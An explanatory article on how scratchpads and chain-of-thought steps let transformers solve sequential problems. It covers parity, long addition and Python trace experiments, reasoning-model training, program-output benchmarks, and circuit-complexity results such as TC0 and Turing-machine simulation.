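# Scratchpads and Intermediate Steps: How Transformers Solve Sequential Problems in Text and in Images

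## What is a scratchpad, and which tasks call for one?

A scratchpad is a series of intermediate results that a language model writes before its answer and can reread as it continues. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) introduced the technique for transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, and tested it on long addition and on running computer programs.

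A simpler example is checking whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A person can see at a glance that 1 0 1 1 does, because it has three. For a string of two hundred symbols, most people would go from left to right and keep a running result of 1 if the count so far is odd and 0 if it is even.

| Symbol read | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of 1s so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
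| Running result | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last running result is the answer. Computer scientists call this problem parity, and it appears throughout the research on scratchpads because it is easy to state but surprisingly hard to learn for a transformer that must answer immediately.

### From input to answer

A transformer processes text as tokens, the units that a program first cuts the text into. A token can be a word, a piece of a word or a single character. Nye and colleagues put spaces between digits so that each digit became its own token, and in the parity example each bit is also one token.

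The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position, and sends the vectors through a fixed stack of layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the standard design, in which each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. For each position, it scores the relevance of that position and the ones before it, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to combine information from those positions' vectors. The second, a small feed-forward network, then transforms the vector at each position separately. The next layer repeats both steps on the results.

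After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It then outputs the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. One run through the layers is called a forward pass. To generate longer text, the software appends the new token to the input and runs another forward pass, repeating this until the model outputs a token that marks the end.

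Each layer of a transformer processes all positions at the same time, so the model can do a lot of work in parallel. But steps that depend on earlier results have to run in successive layers. A result that first appears in layer 10 is available to layer 11 and above, but not to layer 3, which has already finished. If each layer contributes one dependent operation, a model with L layers can perform L of them before its first output token, however hard the question is.

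A written token gets around this limit because it enters at the bottom of the stack, so the first layer of the next pass can use what the last layer of the previous pass produced. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that this is the only way for information to get from later layers back to earlier ones in a standard transformer. The limit takes a different form in some experimental designs, which feed back hidden vectors instead of words or run the same layers in a loop. *Compressed Chain of Thought* (2024) calculates that, in an ideal case, about D/L extra tokens should be enough for a task with D dependent steps, because each extra token saves the work of one pass and lets the next pass add L more steps. Those tokens are dense vectors that can hold a lot of intermediate work. A written digit holds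 far less, and a practical scratchpad often uses several tokens for a single step.

"One operation per layer" is only a rough unit. Adding up n numbers two at a time takes about log₂ n rounds, so a layer that averages over a long input contains many operations in succession. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore count the longest chain of elementary operations between one readable token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum input length, they get upper bounds of 4,490 for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest. For a standard transformer, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, approximate the figure as

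L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

where d is the length of the vectors, S is the number of tokens in the sequence, and both logarithms are rounded up. Doubling the input thus adds one elementary operation per layer, whereas keeping a running result over twice as many bits takes twice as many steps. At some length the steps outnumber the operations available in one pass.

Newer models have not escaped this by becoming much deeper. Sheffield and colleagues find no open model that reasons in text with a chain longer than 17,000, and only slow growth in recent years. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Developers have increased sequential computation mainly by having models write more.

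### Tasks made of dependent steps

The usual method for a sequential algorithmic task is a series of steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. *Why Prompt Design Matters and Works* (2025) lists counting, keeping track of a chess game and marking visited places in a search as examples. In chess, the board after move 30 depends on that move and on the board after move 29. A network could skip the intermediate boards by memorising the final board for each list of moves, but the number of lists grows exponentially with the length of the game. The number of bit strings also grows exponentially with their length, so a table of all four-bit strings has 16 entries, while a table of all thirty-bit strings has more than a billion.

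Some tasks that people solve step by step don't have to be solved that way. Parity, for example, doesn't depend on the order of the bits, so one can add them all at once and check whether the total is odd. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) calls problems "inherently serial" if no such shortcut solves them correctly, and proposes that simulating many interacting bodies and answering mathematical questions are among them. The hypothesis concerns the worst case, so a parallel method may still solve most instances that occur in practice, or give a useful approximation. So when a model answers a sequential-looking question correctly straight away, it may have carried out the steps inside its layers or used a shortcut that fails on harder instances.

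In their experiments, Li and colleagues treated parity as a problem that a shallow transformer can solve in parallel. They compared it with tasks such as applying a long list of reorderings one after another, which most theorists believe has no fast parallel solution. They argue that a model's depth limits how many serial computations it can do without written steps, and that writing T steps raises this limit to T.

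### Direct prediction, scratchpad and chain of thought

In direct prediction, the model receives 1 0 1 1 and must output the answer as its next token. A single forward pass must combine all four bits, because changing any one of them changes the answer.

With a scratchpad the model first outputs 1, the running result for the first bit. The software appends it, and the next pass starts from the original string followed by that 1. The model combines the second bit, 0, with the last running result and outputs 1 again. The third bit turns the result into 0 and the fourth turns it back into 1. Each pass now has to find and combine only two symbols, the next bit and the latest result, however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin (2024) used this same running-parity scratchpad in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*

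*Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) describes another scratchpad for the same question, which works like a knockout tournament. It combines the bits in pairs, so that 1 and 0 give 1 while 1 and 1 give 0, and then combines the two results into the final 1. For k bits, this produces k − 1 results in only about log₂ k levels, and the results within a level do not depend on each other. Someone has to choose between such layouts, and the choice affects how much the model must do at each step. For a computer program, one ready-made option is its trace, the record of the program's successive states as it runs.

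A chain of thought is looser than a scratchpad. It is reasoning in ordinary language, such as "The string has three 1s, and three is an odd number." A model may produce it because a prompt asks for it or because reinforcement learning has rewarded it. Papers don't always distinguish the two terms. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) treats them as names for one method, and theoretical papers often write "chain of thought" when the steps are just running results.

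Bare running results and free-form reasoning still differ in practice. Every entry in the scratchpad 1, 1, 0, 1 has a definite meaning, and anyone can check it against the input. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, point out that a chain of thought does not by itself tie the words to a well-defined state or ensure that each step follows validly from the last. The text can be fluent and consistent and still have no causal connection with the answer. A finding about running results therefore may not apply to free-form reasoning, or vice versa.

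### Teaching the steps and testing the result

A model can learn to use a scratchpad from examples that contain the correct intermediate results. This is step supervision. Suppose that, at the four steps of the example, the model gives the correct symbol the probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄. Step supervision adjusts the weights so as to reduce

−(log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄),

averaged over many strings. The penalty is large wherever the model thought the correct symbol unlikely, so a mistake at the second step produces a correction aimed at the second step. Training on the answer alone penalises only the last term, and the model gets no direct indication of where it went wrong.

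Step supervision usually comes with teacher forcing, which means that during training the model always continues from the correct earlier steps, not from its own output. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, note that a model trained this way may cope badly with its own errors. For example, on the earlier string 1 0 1 1, the model might write 0 instead of 1 at the second step. Under teacher forcing, the third step would still start from the correct 1. In use, the model continues from its mistaken 0. Its next two steps, 1 and then 0, follow correctly from that mistake, so it wrongly reports that the number of 1s is even.

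The best way to see how well a model has learned the procedure is to test it on problems unlike those in its training. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses problems of a kind or size that the training data did not contain. For instance, Nye and colleagues trained models to add numbers of up to eight digits and also tested them on numbers of nine and ten digits. Success on longer problems is called length generalisation. A test can also be OOD when the problems are the same length as those in training. For example, the string 1 0 1 1 is OOD for a model trained only on four-bit strings with at most two 1s.

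A model may fail such a test, or fail to learn the task at all, because of limited expressivity or limited learnability. In the first case, no setting of its weights can compute the task. In the second, one exists, but training doesn't find it with a feasible amount of data and computation. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) calls expressivity the simpler question and concentrates on learnability. Parity shows that transformers can struggle to learn a task even when they are able to compute it. According to *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026), computing parity at every input length takes at least two layers, and four are enough under fairly realistic conditions. Ordinary language models have far more layers, but *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) reports that practical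 transformers consistently struggle to learn parity on long inputs, and that written steps help.

A task may call for a scratchpad because it has more dependent steps than a model can carry out in one pass, or because training cannot find the direct solution even though one exists. Parity is an example of the second case. For parity, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) derive an upper bound on a trained model's error on new strings in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*. The bound grows linearly with the number of bits when the model writes intermediate steps and exponentially when it does not. It applies to an idealised learner, and because it is only an upper bound, it does not establish that a real model's errors would grow exponentially.

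### Images as tokens and as steps

Transformers can process pictures in much the same way as text. A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches, turns each patch into a vector and treats the vectors as tokens, so that attention relates patches to one another as it relates words. For many pictures, a few patches reveal a lot about the answer. In *Chain-of-Sketch*, Lotfi, Fini and colleagues (2024) give the example of a patch with whiskers, which makes "cat" a much likelier label. But a handful of patches usually doesn't show whether a path connects two points in a maze, and people tend to trace the route with a pen. The counterpart of a running result is then an image of the same maze, with the cells reachable from the start coloured in a little further than before. A model can output such an image and use it as input for the next step. Unlike a written bit, which is either right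 or wrong, a generated picture can be slightly off in many places at once, so a model trained only on perfect pictures gets unfamiliar input as soon as it has to continue from its own.

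## What did the first scratchpad experiments show?

Attempts to make neural networks carry out algorithms are older than the transformer. In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained a recurrent network, which reads one character at a time and carries its memory forward in a vector, to print the output of short Python programs. It also added nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy, but when they scored each digit, they gave it the correct earlier digits of the sum. In *Neural Turing Machines* (2014), Graves, Wayne and Danihelka gave a network a separate memory it could read and write. After training on sequences of up to 20 items, it copied a sequence of 120 with one mistake, a repeated item that shifted the rest. The closest forerunner of the scratchpad was *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, in which Reed and de Freitas (2015) trained a network on complete execution traces.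 For addition, they gave it a scratch pad, a grid with rows for the two numbers, the carries and the sum. A few months later, in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) let a network learn how many steps to spend on an input before answering. On parity problems with up to 64 symbols, the network was wrong almost 40% of the time without this option, compared with 50% for random guessing. With it, the error fell below 5%, as long as the penalty for extra steps was low.

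Separate memories, pointers and learned stopping rules all need special architectures. Nye and colleagues kept the ordinary transformer and changed the text it had to produce.

### Adding 29 and 57

The main example is the sum 29 + 57. For direct prediction, the model receives "2 9 + 5 7" and has to output "8 6". With a scratchpad, it first writes out the long addition that children learn at school. Two markers show where the scratchpad begins and ends.

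| Text the model writes | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0 | The model copies the problem and sets the carry to 0. |
| 2 + 5 , 6 C: 1 | 9 + 7 = 16, so 6 goes into the result and the carry becomes 1. |
| , 8 6 C: 0 | 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, and the carry returns to 0. |
| 0 8 6 | The last carry goes in front of the result. |
| 8 6 | After the end of the scratchpad, the model gives the answer without the leading zero. |

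The digits still to be added are on the left of the comma, and the result grows on the right, so each line contains everything needed to compute the next. This requires a lot of copying. For two n-digit numbers, the successive states contain about 1.5n² digits in total, so doubling the length of the numbers makes the scratchpad about four times as long.

Nye and colleagues gave four reasons for expecting a scratchpad to help. A model can spend more computation on a harder problem, because each extra line takes more forward passes. It can also leave intermediate results in the text and look them up through attention, so its internal vectors don't have to hold everything at once. Writing also makes the model choose a definite symbol, so a vector that encodes something close to a 6 becomes exactly 6, and small numerical errors don't build up as they can in a Neural Turing Machine, which passes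 vectors from step to step. Finally, a person can read the scratchpad, find the line that went wrong and improve the format.

Choosing a symbol removes only small errors. A wrong digit still causes errors in later lines, as a wrong bit does in parity. The experiments compared whole scratchpads with direct prediction, so they don't show how much each of the four reasons contributes.

### Addition and polynomials

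All the models were pretrained on web pages and dialogue. Nye and colleagues adapted them to the tasks in two ways. One was fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights by training it further on examples of the task. The other was few-shot prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged and puts a few solved examples before the question.

For addition, the researchers fine-tuned models with 2 million to 1 billion parameters (weights) on 100,000 sums of numbers with one to eight digits. Some models learned with scratchpads and others with answers only. They tested the models on 10,000 new sums of the same lengths, 1,000 sums of nine-digit numbers and 1,000 of ten-digit numbers. Above a certain size, models with scratchpads could solve sums of the familiar lengths, while even the largest model without one failed. On nine and ten digits, the models without scratchpads failed completely, while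 those with scratchpads kept improving as they got larger. Two extra digits are a modest test of length generalisation, and later work on much longer numbers has used other formats.

Nye and colleagues also checked whether training on scratchpads had simply made the models better at addition, so that they didn't need to write out the steps when tested. This was plausible because each line of a scratchpad gives the model a correct carry and a correct partial sum to learn from, in addition to the final answer. The researchers took models that had learned to use the scratchpad and fine-tuned them again to give the answer directly. The retrained models did not do significantly better than models that had never seen a scratchpad.

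So the extra information during training can't explain the improvement on its own. The models also had to write the steps while solving the problem. But that information may still have been necessary, because a model has to learn which steps to write. The control tested only an abrupt switch to direct answers, and later researchers have tried removing the steps gradually.

The second task was to evaluate polynomials of degree three or less, with whole-number coefficients and inputs between −10 and 10. The scratchpad gives each term its own line. For −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, the lines contain −7, 7 and 5, and the model then writes the total, 5. With four solved examples in its prompt, a 137-billion-parameter model got 8.8% of the answers right without the scratchpad and 20.1% with it. After fine-tuning on 10,000 polynomials, an 8-billion-parameter model got 31.8% right without the scratchpad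 and 50.7% with it.

That still leaves about half the answers wrong. One likely reason is that a single line can require several operations. For example, at x = 9, the model has to square 9, multiply 81 by −7 and write −567, with nowhere to write the 81. A scratchpad also doesn't help if the model already has a better way to do the task. In *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, Akyürek and Akyürek (2022) found that a digit-by-digit scratchpad in the prompt did not beat the plain question format familiar to GPT-3, though the scratchpad helped a great deal once they put commas between the digits.

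### Running Python programs

People had to design the steps for addition and polynomials by hand, but running a program produces its trace automatically. Nye and colleagues used traces that alternate each line of code with the values of all local variables at that point. One of their small programs sets a counter to 2, then lowers the counter by 1 and doubles a number until the counter reaches 0. If the number starts at 8, the trace shows 16 when the counter is 1 and 32 when it is 0. A model that predicts the output directly has to get from 8 to 32 without writing out these steps.

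The first test used artificial programs of this kind, with small integers, simple loops and if-statements. The model had 137 billion parameters, and was trained on 400 programs and tested on 200. Fine-tuning on traces raised accuracy from 20% to 41.5%. With three examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, accuracy rose from 11% to 26.5%, but only after Nye and colleagues changed the scoring. The last line of a trace was supposed to call the result "output", but the prompted model kept using the variable's name from the program. It would have scored close to zero under the original rule. Nye and colleagues accepted the other name, which seems fair for measuring whether the model can follow a program, since every value is correct in the example they give. Still, they changed the rule after seeing the answers, so the fine-tuned result is cleaner evidence.

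The next experiments used programs written by people, from the MBPP collection. Each task has a program and three test inputs, and the programs use text, lists, dictionaries, library functions and recursion. The table gives two scores for each model. A task counts as solved only if the model gets all three outputs right, while the score for single runs counts each output separately.

| Training data | Direct: tasks solved | Direct: single runs | Scratchpad: tasks solved | Scratchpad: single runs |
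|---|---|---|---|---|
| 374 MBPP tasks | 10.3% | 22.0% | 5.1% | 24.6% |
| The same, plus programs the model wrote | 5.1% | 12.3% | 17.3% | 35.5% |
| All of these, plus contest programs and single lines of code | not reported | not reported | 26.6% | 46.0% |

When trained on only the 374 original tasks, the scratchpad model did worse than the direct model on the main score, the share of tasks solved completely (5.1% versus 10.3%). It did slightly better on single runs, but about a fifth of its correct outputs belonged to tasks it solved completely, compared with nearly half for the direct model. The test set was small, so the gap on the main score is only about 11 tasks.

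To get more data, Nye and colleagues had the 137-billion-parameter model write 80 candidate programs for each training task. They ran the candidates on the original inputs and dropped any that crashed, which left 17,000 new programs. Many of these did not do what the task asked, but they were still usable for training because even a wrong program has a correct trace. With this data, the scratchpad model solved more than three times as many tasks as before, while the direct model fell from 10.3% to 5.1%. A plausible explanation is that the model learns from a trace what each line does and can reuse that knowledge in other programs, but learns much less from a faulty program's output alone.

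The best result, 26.6%, came after further training on about 670,000 traces of programs that people had submitted to coding contests, and on roughly 9 million examples of a single line of code. One of those lines halves a variable and rounds down, changing its value from 15 to 7. That model reproduced almost 42% of the test traces without a mistake. No direct model received the same extra data, so the difference between 26.6% and 10.3% reflects both the scratchpad and the larger training set. The fairest comparison is between 17.3% and 5.1%, because both of those models learned from the same programs.

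Length was the main practical limit. The model could write at most 512 tokens, and a trace repeats the variables after every line of code. Only 212 of the 500 test tasks had traces that fit this window for all three inputs, and the reported scores cover only those tasks. The test therefore left out programs with longer runs, where step-by-step work should matter most. Addition would hit the same limit, because adding two twenty-digit numbers in the format above takes more than 600 digits. Training on traces also made the model somewhat worse at writing programs. It could solve 54% of the MBPP tasks, compared with 62% for the original model.

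### From scratchpads to chain of thought

Scratchpads also required hand-designed steps, but chain-of-thought prompting largely removed this limit for very large models. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight solved word problems in the prompt, with the reasoning in ordinary sentences, and did no fine-tuning. One test question described a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model replied 27 when the solved problems gave only answers, but when they included the reasoning, it worked out that 3 apples were left and added 6 to get 9. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the method more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model and the largest version of Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters.

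The gains appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and often did worse than when they answered directly. Nye and colleagues had, however, taught long addition to models with at most 1 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on many thousands of examples. A prompt with eight examples can only draw on skills the model already has.

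Wei and colleagues also tested a version of parity in words. A coin starts heads up, some people flip it and others don't, and the task is to determine whether it is still heads up. PaLM could answer directly when there were as many potential flips as in the examples. With more potential flips, direct answers failed, while chain of thought still helped but was less accurate than on the shorter problems.

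Wei and colleagues ran two controls that complement the retraining experiment on addition. In one, the model wrote dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation it needed. In the other, it gave its reasoning after the answer. Both did about as well as direct answers. This suggests that the content of the steps matters and that the steps have to come first, although the models had never learned to use dots. Wei and colleagues also read 50 solutions in which LaMDA, another Google model, had reached the right answer. The reasoning was also correct in 48 of them, and in the other two the model had reached the right answer by chance.

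### Learning to reason by reinforcement

Chain-of-thought prompting still relied on people to write the examples. Nye and colleagues had proposed at the end of their paper that a model could instead learn to use its scratchpad through reinforcement learning. It would try its own steps and receive a reward for a correct answer, with a smaller reward the more tokens it used. They hoped that a model would then transfer skills between tasks, for example from long addition to polynomials.

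Developers now train reasoning models in much this way. In *CWM* (2025), Meta's FAIR CodeGen team describes the Code World Model, a model with 32 billion parameters that learned to reason about mathematics and code by reinforcement. Its reward included a penalty for length. A correct answer earned the full reward of 1 if it stayed below a soft limit δ. Above that limit, the reward fell in a straight line and reached −1 at 64,000 tokens. For a correct answer of ℓ tokens, with ℓ between δ and 64,000, this gives

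reward = 1 − 2(ℓ − δ)/(64,000 − δ).

At the start of training, δ was 8,000, so a correct answer of 36,000 tokens received no reward. Meta then gradually raised δ to 64,000, at which point the penalty disappeared. Nye and colleagues had imagined a permanent incentive to be brief, but Meta used one only to stop the model from writing at excessive length early in training, and later allowed it scratchpads more than a hundred times as long as the 512 tokens of 2021.

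### Models trained on program traces

The Code World Model also builds directly on the experiments on Python. Before the reinforcement stage, Meta trained it on traces of more than 120 million Python functions and on traces from contest programs and software repositories. The traces use much the same format as in 2021, alternating lines of code with the values of the local variables. An ellipsis now replaces any variable that has not changed, so the model has less to copy.

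To measure the effect of the traces, the team trained smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, on different mixtures of data. Adding traces raised the score on CruxEval, a benchmark where the model predicts the output of short Python functions, from 44.6% to 73.9%. The traces made almost no difference on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix faults in real software (18.6% without traces and 18.4% with them). This suggests that knowing what code will do is only a small part of repairing a large program.

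After supervised fine-tuning, the full-size model scored 87.3% on CruxEval when it wrote out a trace in a strict format and 83.3% when it reasoned in ordinary language. After reinforcement learning, the trace score was almost unchanged at 87.7%, but the score for reasoning in ordinary language rose to 94.3%. The final model scored 66.6% when it had to answer directly. Reasoning in ordinary language took 1,164 tokens on average, compared with 497 for the trace.

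Several projects have since combined the two. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite recorded traces in ordinary language, and discarded any explanation that ended with the wrong output. Such explanations can summarize a long loop in one sentence and include the purpose of a step. Fine-tuning on data that included them raised the CruxEval score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 48.5% to 75.5%. Maimon and colleagues then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correctly predicted output and −1 for a wrong one. They trained a version of the Code World Model both to write contest programs and to predict outputs. Its predictions about its own programs were right 80.2% of the time, compared with 57.7% for the version Meta had released. They also had a model write several solutions to a problem, simulate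 each on the public tests and submit the one that seemed to pass the most, which improved its success rate by up to 5.5 percentage points.

A full trace includes every line, even when only one moment in the run matters. Programmers usually skip ahead with a debugger, a tool that pauses a program at a chosen line. In *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026) trained models to do the same. Given a program and a command such as "go to line 12", the model predicts the variables at that point without writing the states in between. Their 32-billion-parameter model got more than 90% of these predictions right for the main commands, and scored 83.2% on predicting CruxEval outputs. Other developers are producing traces as general training material. *CodeAlchemy* (2026), for example, uses a language model to add 15 to 25 reporting points to a program, so that a run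 records chosen events instead of every line. It leaves out about three quarters of the files because they don't produce a usable trace.

### How well models predict program output now

CruxEval functions have at most 13 lines, and the best models now get most of them right. A harder benchmark, from *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), has 400 cases based on 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to difficult contest problems. In each case, the model has to predict the program's final output for two inputs, one that leads to a short run and one that leads to a longer run. It also has to predict the values of certain variables during and after a loop in the longer run. The models have no tools, so they can't run the code. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the three models that were tested with reasoning both on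 and off.

| Model | Reasoning | Output, short run | Output, long run | Variables inside the loop | Variables after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | off | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
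| Qwen3.8-27B | off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Overall, GPT-5.6 Sol got 74.8% right with reasoning and 25.2% without it. "Off" is slightly misleading for this model, because OpenAI's lowest setting still permits minimal reasoning. The settings also use different amounts of computation at different companies, so the table is better for comparing each model with and without reasoning than for ranking the models. Writing steps improved each model's score by much more than Nye and colleagues measured in any of their Python experiments, and the programs here were far more complicated.

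Longer runs remain harder even with reasoning. In one pair of inputs, the program goes through its loop 5 times on the short input and 1,002 times on the long one. Across 2,397 such pairs in Python, a model was right only on the short run 528 times and only on the long run 147 times. The number of steps may not be the only cause, since the longer inputs often lead to larger numbers, longer answers or different branches of the program. Models also get almost every question wrong on some programs. On 120 questions about a single routine from a network-analysis library, the best result was 6 correct answers.

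On long runs, GPT-5.6 Sol was right about the final output more often than about the intermediate variables. This is puzzling at first, because a model that followed the program line by line would compute those variables before reaching the output. Part of the gap may come from the form of the question, which asks for several exact values at once. But a model can also get the output without simulating the loop, by recognising a well-known algorithm or finding a formula for it. The scores are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

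## What can a transformer compute with written steps that it cannot compute without them?

A model that fails to predict an answer directly might have succeeded with more data or longer training. A theorem about expressivity can rule this out, because it covers every possible setting of the weights. Researchers prove such theorems by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, which theorists have studied for decades.

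### Circuits of constant depth

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, without loops, that computes an output bit from input bits. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) uses four types of gate: NOT, AND, OR and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation takes, much like the number of layers in a transformer.

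Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem such as parity needs a separate circuit for every input length n. A problem belongs to the class TC0 if its circuits can keep the same depth at all lengths while their size grows no faster than a polynomial such as n² or n³. The smaller class AC0 has the same limits but does not allow majority gates.

AC0 circuits cannot compute parity, but TC0 circuits can. A majority gate with extra inputs fixed at 0 or 1 can test whether at least k bits are 1. For the string 1011, the tests for at least one, two, three and four 1s give 1, 1, 1 and 0. The number of 1s is odd, because there are at least three but not four. A string of two hundred bits needs two hundred tests, but they run in parallel, so the depth does not change.

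### Why direct prediction stays inside TC0

A transformer layer multiplies numbers, adds them up over all positions and divides. TC0 circuits can do all of this at constant depth, even when they add n numbers of n bits each, so a constant-depth circuit can replace each layer. The number of layers doesn't grow with the input, so stacking these circuits gives a circuit that also has constant depth.

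The argument requires limited precision. Theorists usually allow about log n bits per number, which is enough to give each position its own index (10 bits for a thousand tokens, 20 for a million). Rounding complicates the proof because real hardware rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, give an example in a very small number format that can't represent 9 and rounds it to 8, so (1 + 4) + 5 is 10 but 1 + (4 + 5) is 8.

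Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with log n bits stays in TC0 despite such rounding if it uses fixed-point numbers, which have no exponent. They left the question open for floating-point numbers of growing precision. If the number of bits is constant, as it is in practice, the model can compute only problems in AC0. A transformer with fixed depth and fixed precision therefore cannot compute parity at every length, whatever its weights. Constructions that do so with two or four layers relax one of these conditions, for example by letting the numbers gain digits as the input grows.

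TC0 may still overstate what real transformers can do. Li and colleagues showed that transformers with log n bits of precision can compute everything in TC0 if their vectors can also grow longer with the input. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) lists as a conjecture that, with vectors of constant length, these transformers cannot solve some problems in TC0.

### Rearranging five objects

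The standard example of a problem that probably lies outside TC0 is applying a long list of permutations (reorderings) to five objects. Each instruction in the table below lists the place each object comes from. For example, 2 3 1 4 5 means that the object in place 2 moves to place 1, the one in place 3 to place 2, and the one in place 1 to place 3.

| Instruction | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
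| (start) | A B C D E |
| 2 3 1 4 5 | B C A D E |
| 1 2 4 5 3 | B C D E A |
| 5 2 3 4 1 | A C D E B |

Unlike in parity, the order of the instructions matters here. Swapping the first two gives B D A E C after two steps instead of B C D E A. Order also matters with three or four objects, but those permutations break down into simpler parts in which order doesn't matter, and TC0 circuits can handle the parts. With five objects, this breakdown is no longer possible.

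Theorists believe that no TC0 circuit can do the task partly because of a theorem that David Barrington proved in 1986. It concerns NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates have at most two inputs and whose depth grows like log n. Barrington showed that a simple constant-depth circuit can translate any problem in NC1 into a list of permutations of five objects. If TC0 circuits could compose these permutations, they could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be equal. Most theorists think the classes are different. If they are, no transformer with fixed depth and log n bits can solve the permutation task directly at every length.

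With a scratchpad, the model writes down the arrangement after each instruction. There are only 120 possible arrangements and 120 possible instructions, so a table with 14,400 entries covers every step, however long the list is.

Li and colleagues tested this by training small transformers from scratch, separately for each input length. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly around 20%, the rate expected from guessing a number from 1 to 5. With the running arrangements written out, the models solved the task well. In a third version, the models learned to predict the running arrangement at each position of the input but could not read their predictions back. These models did not solve the task well, even though they received the same correct intermediate results during training as the models with scratchpads. This supports the earlier finding on addition that the extra training information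 is not enough.

Li and colleagues also trained models to square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime each time. Starting from 3 with the prime 11, the results are 9, 4 and 5. Cryptographers believe that no parallel method speeds this up much. The models had difficulty learning the task without written steps, although a single layer is enough to express the solution with them. Scratchpads made less difference for adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 7, a problem in TC0. On sequences of moderate length, even shallow models did well without reading back their running results, though scratchpads were still much better on long sequences.

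To save computation, Li and colleagues tested the models by giving them the correct earlier steps for each prediction, as in teacher forcing, instead of letting them write whole scratchpads. They counted a solution only if the model predicted every token correctly. This doesn't inflate the scores, because a model that predicts every next token correctly would also write the correct scratchpad by itself.

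*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) later examined related problems with finite groups, such as groups of permutations. Small transformers reached perfect accuracy at every tested input length when they wrote a chain of steps, but fell to chance when the researchers erased it. Open-weight reasoning models given the same problem in words also dropped to the baseline without their chain. A chain of limited length helped them less as the input grew.

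### Computing one gate per token

Permutations are a special case of a general theorem. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer of constant depth can simulate any circuit with T(n) gates, regardless of the circuit's depth, if it writes about T(n) tokens.

In the proof, each token the model writes records the output of one gate. Take a circuit whose two input bits are 0 and 1. Gate 3 applies NOT to the first bit, and gate 4 applies AND to the second bit and gate 3's output. The position encoding, the part of each vector that depends on a token's place in the sequence, contains the instructions for the next gate. At position 2, it specifies NOT and position 1. Attention retrieves the 0 from position 1, the feed-forward network turns it into 1, and the model writes 1 at position 3. The encoding there specifies AND and positions 2 and 3. Both contain 1, so the model writes 1 at position 4,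 which is the circuit's output.

Each forward pass computes just one gate, so a few layers are enough. The vectors need only about log n numbers, because an index of that length can identify each gate.

Li and colleagues build the simulated circuit into the position encodings, which they allow to differ for every input length. With a polynomial number of steps, the model can therefore solve every problem in P/poly, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve. This class includes some problems that no ordinary computer program can solve for all input lengths, because it allows a different circuit for each length. This is a generous definition of what a language model can compute, since a model normally has to use the same weights on short and long inputs.

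### How much does each additional step add?

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, use the same model for inputs of every length and compare it with a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. They show that, on an input of length n, a transformer with t(n) written steps can simulate t(n) steps of a Turing machine. A Turing machine can also simulate a transformer with t(n) written steps, in roughly t(n)² + n² steps. The terms are squared because each new token can attend to all the earlier ones.

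| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC0 |
| About log n | At most problems that a computer can solve with a memory of about log n bits |
| About n | All regular languages, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| About n² | Also whether one point in a directed graph can be reached from another |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

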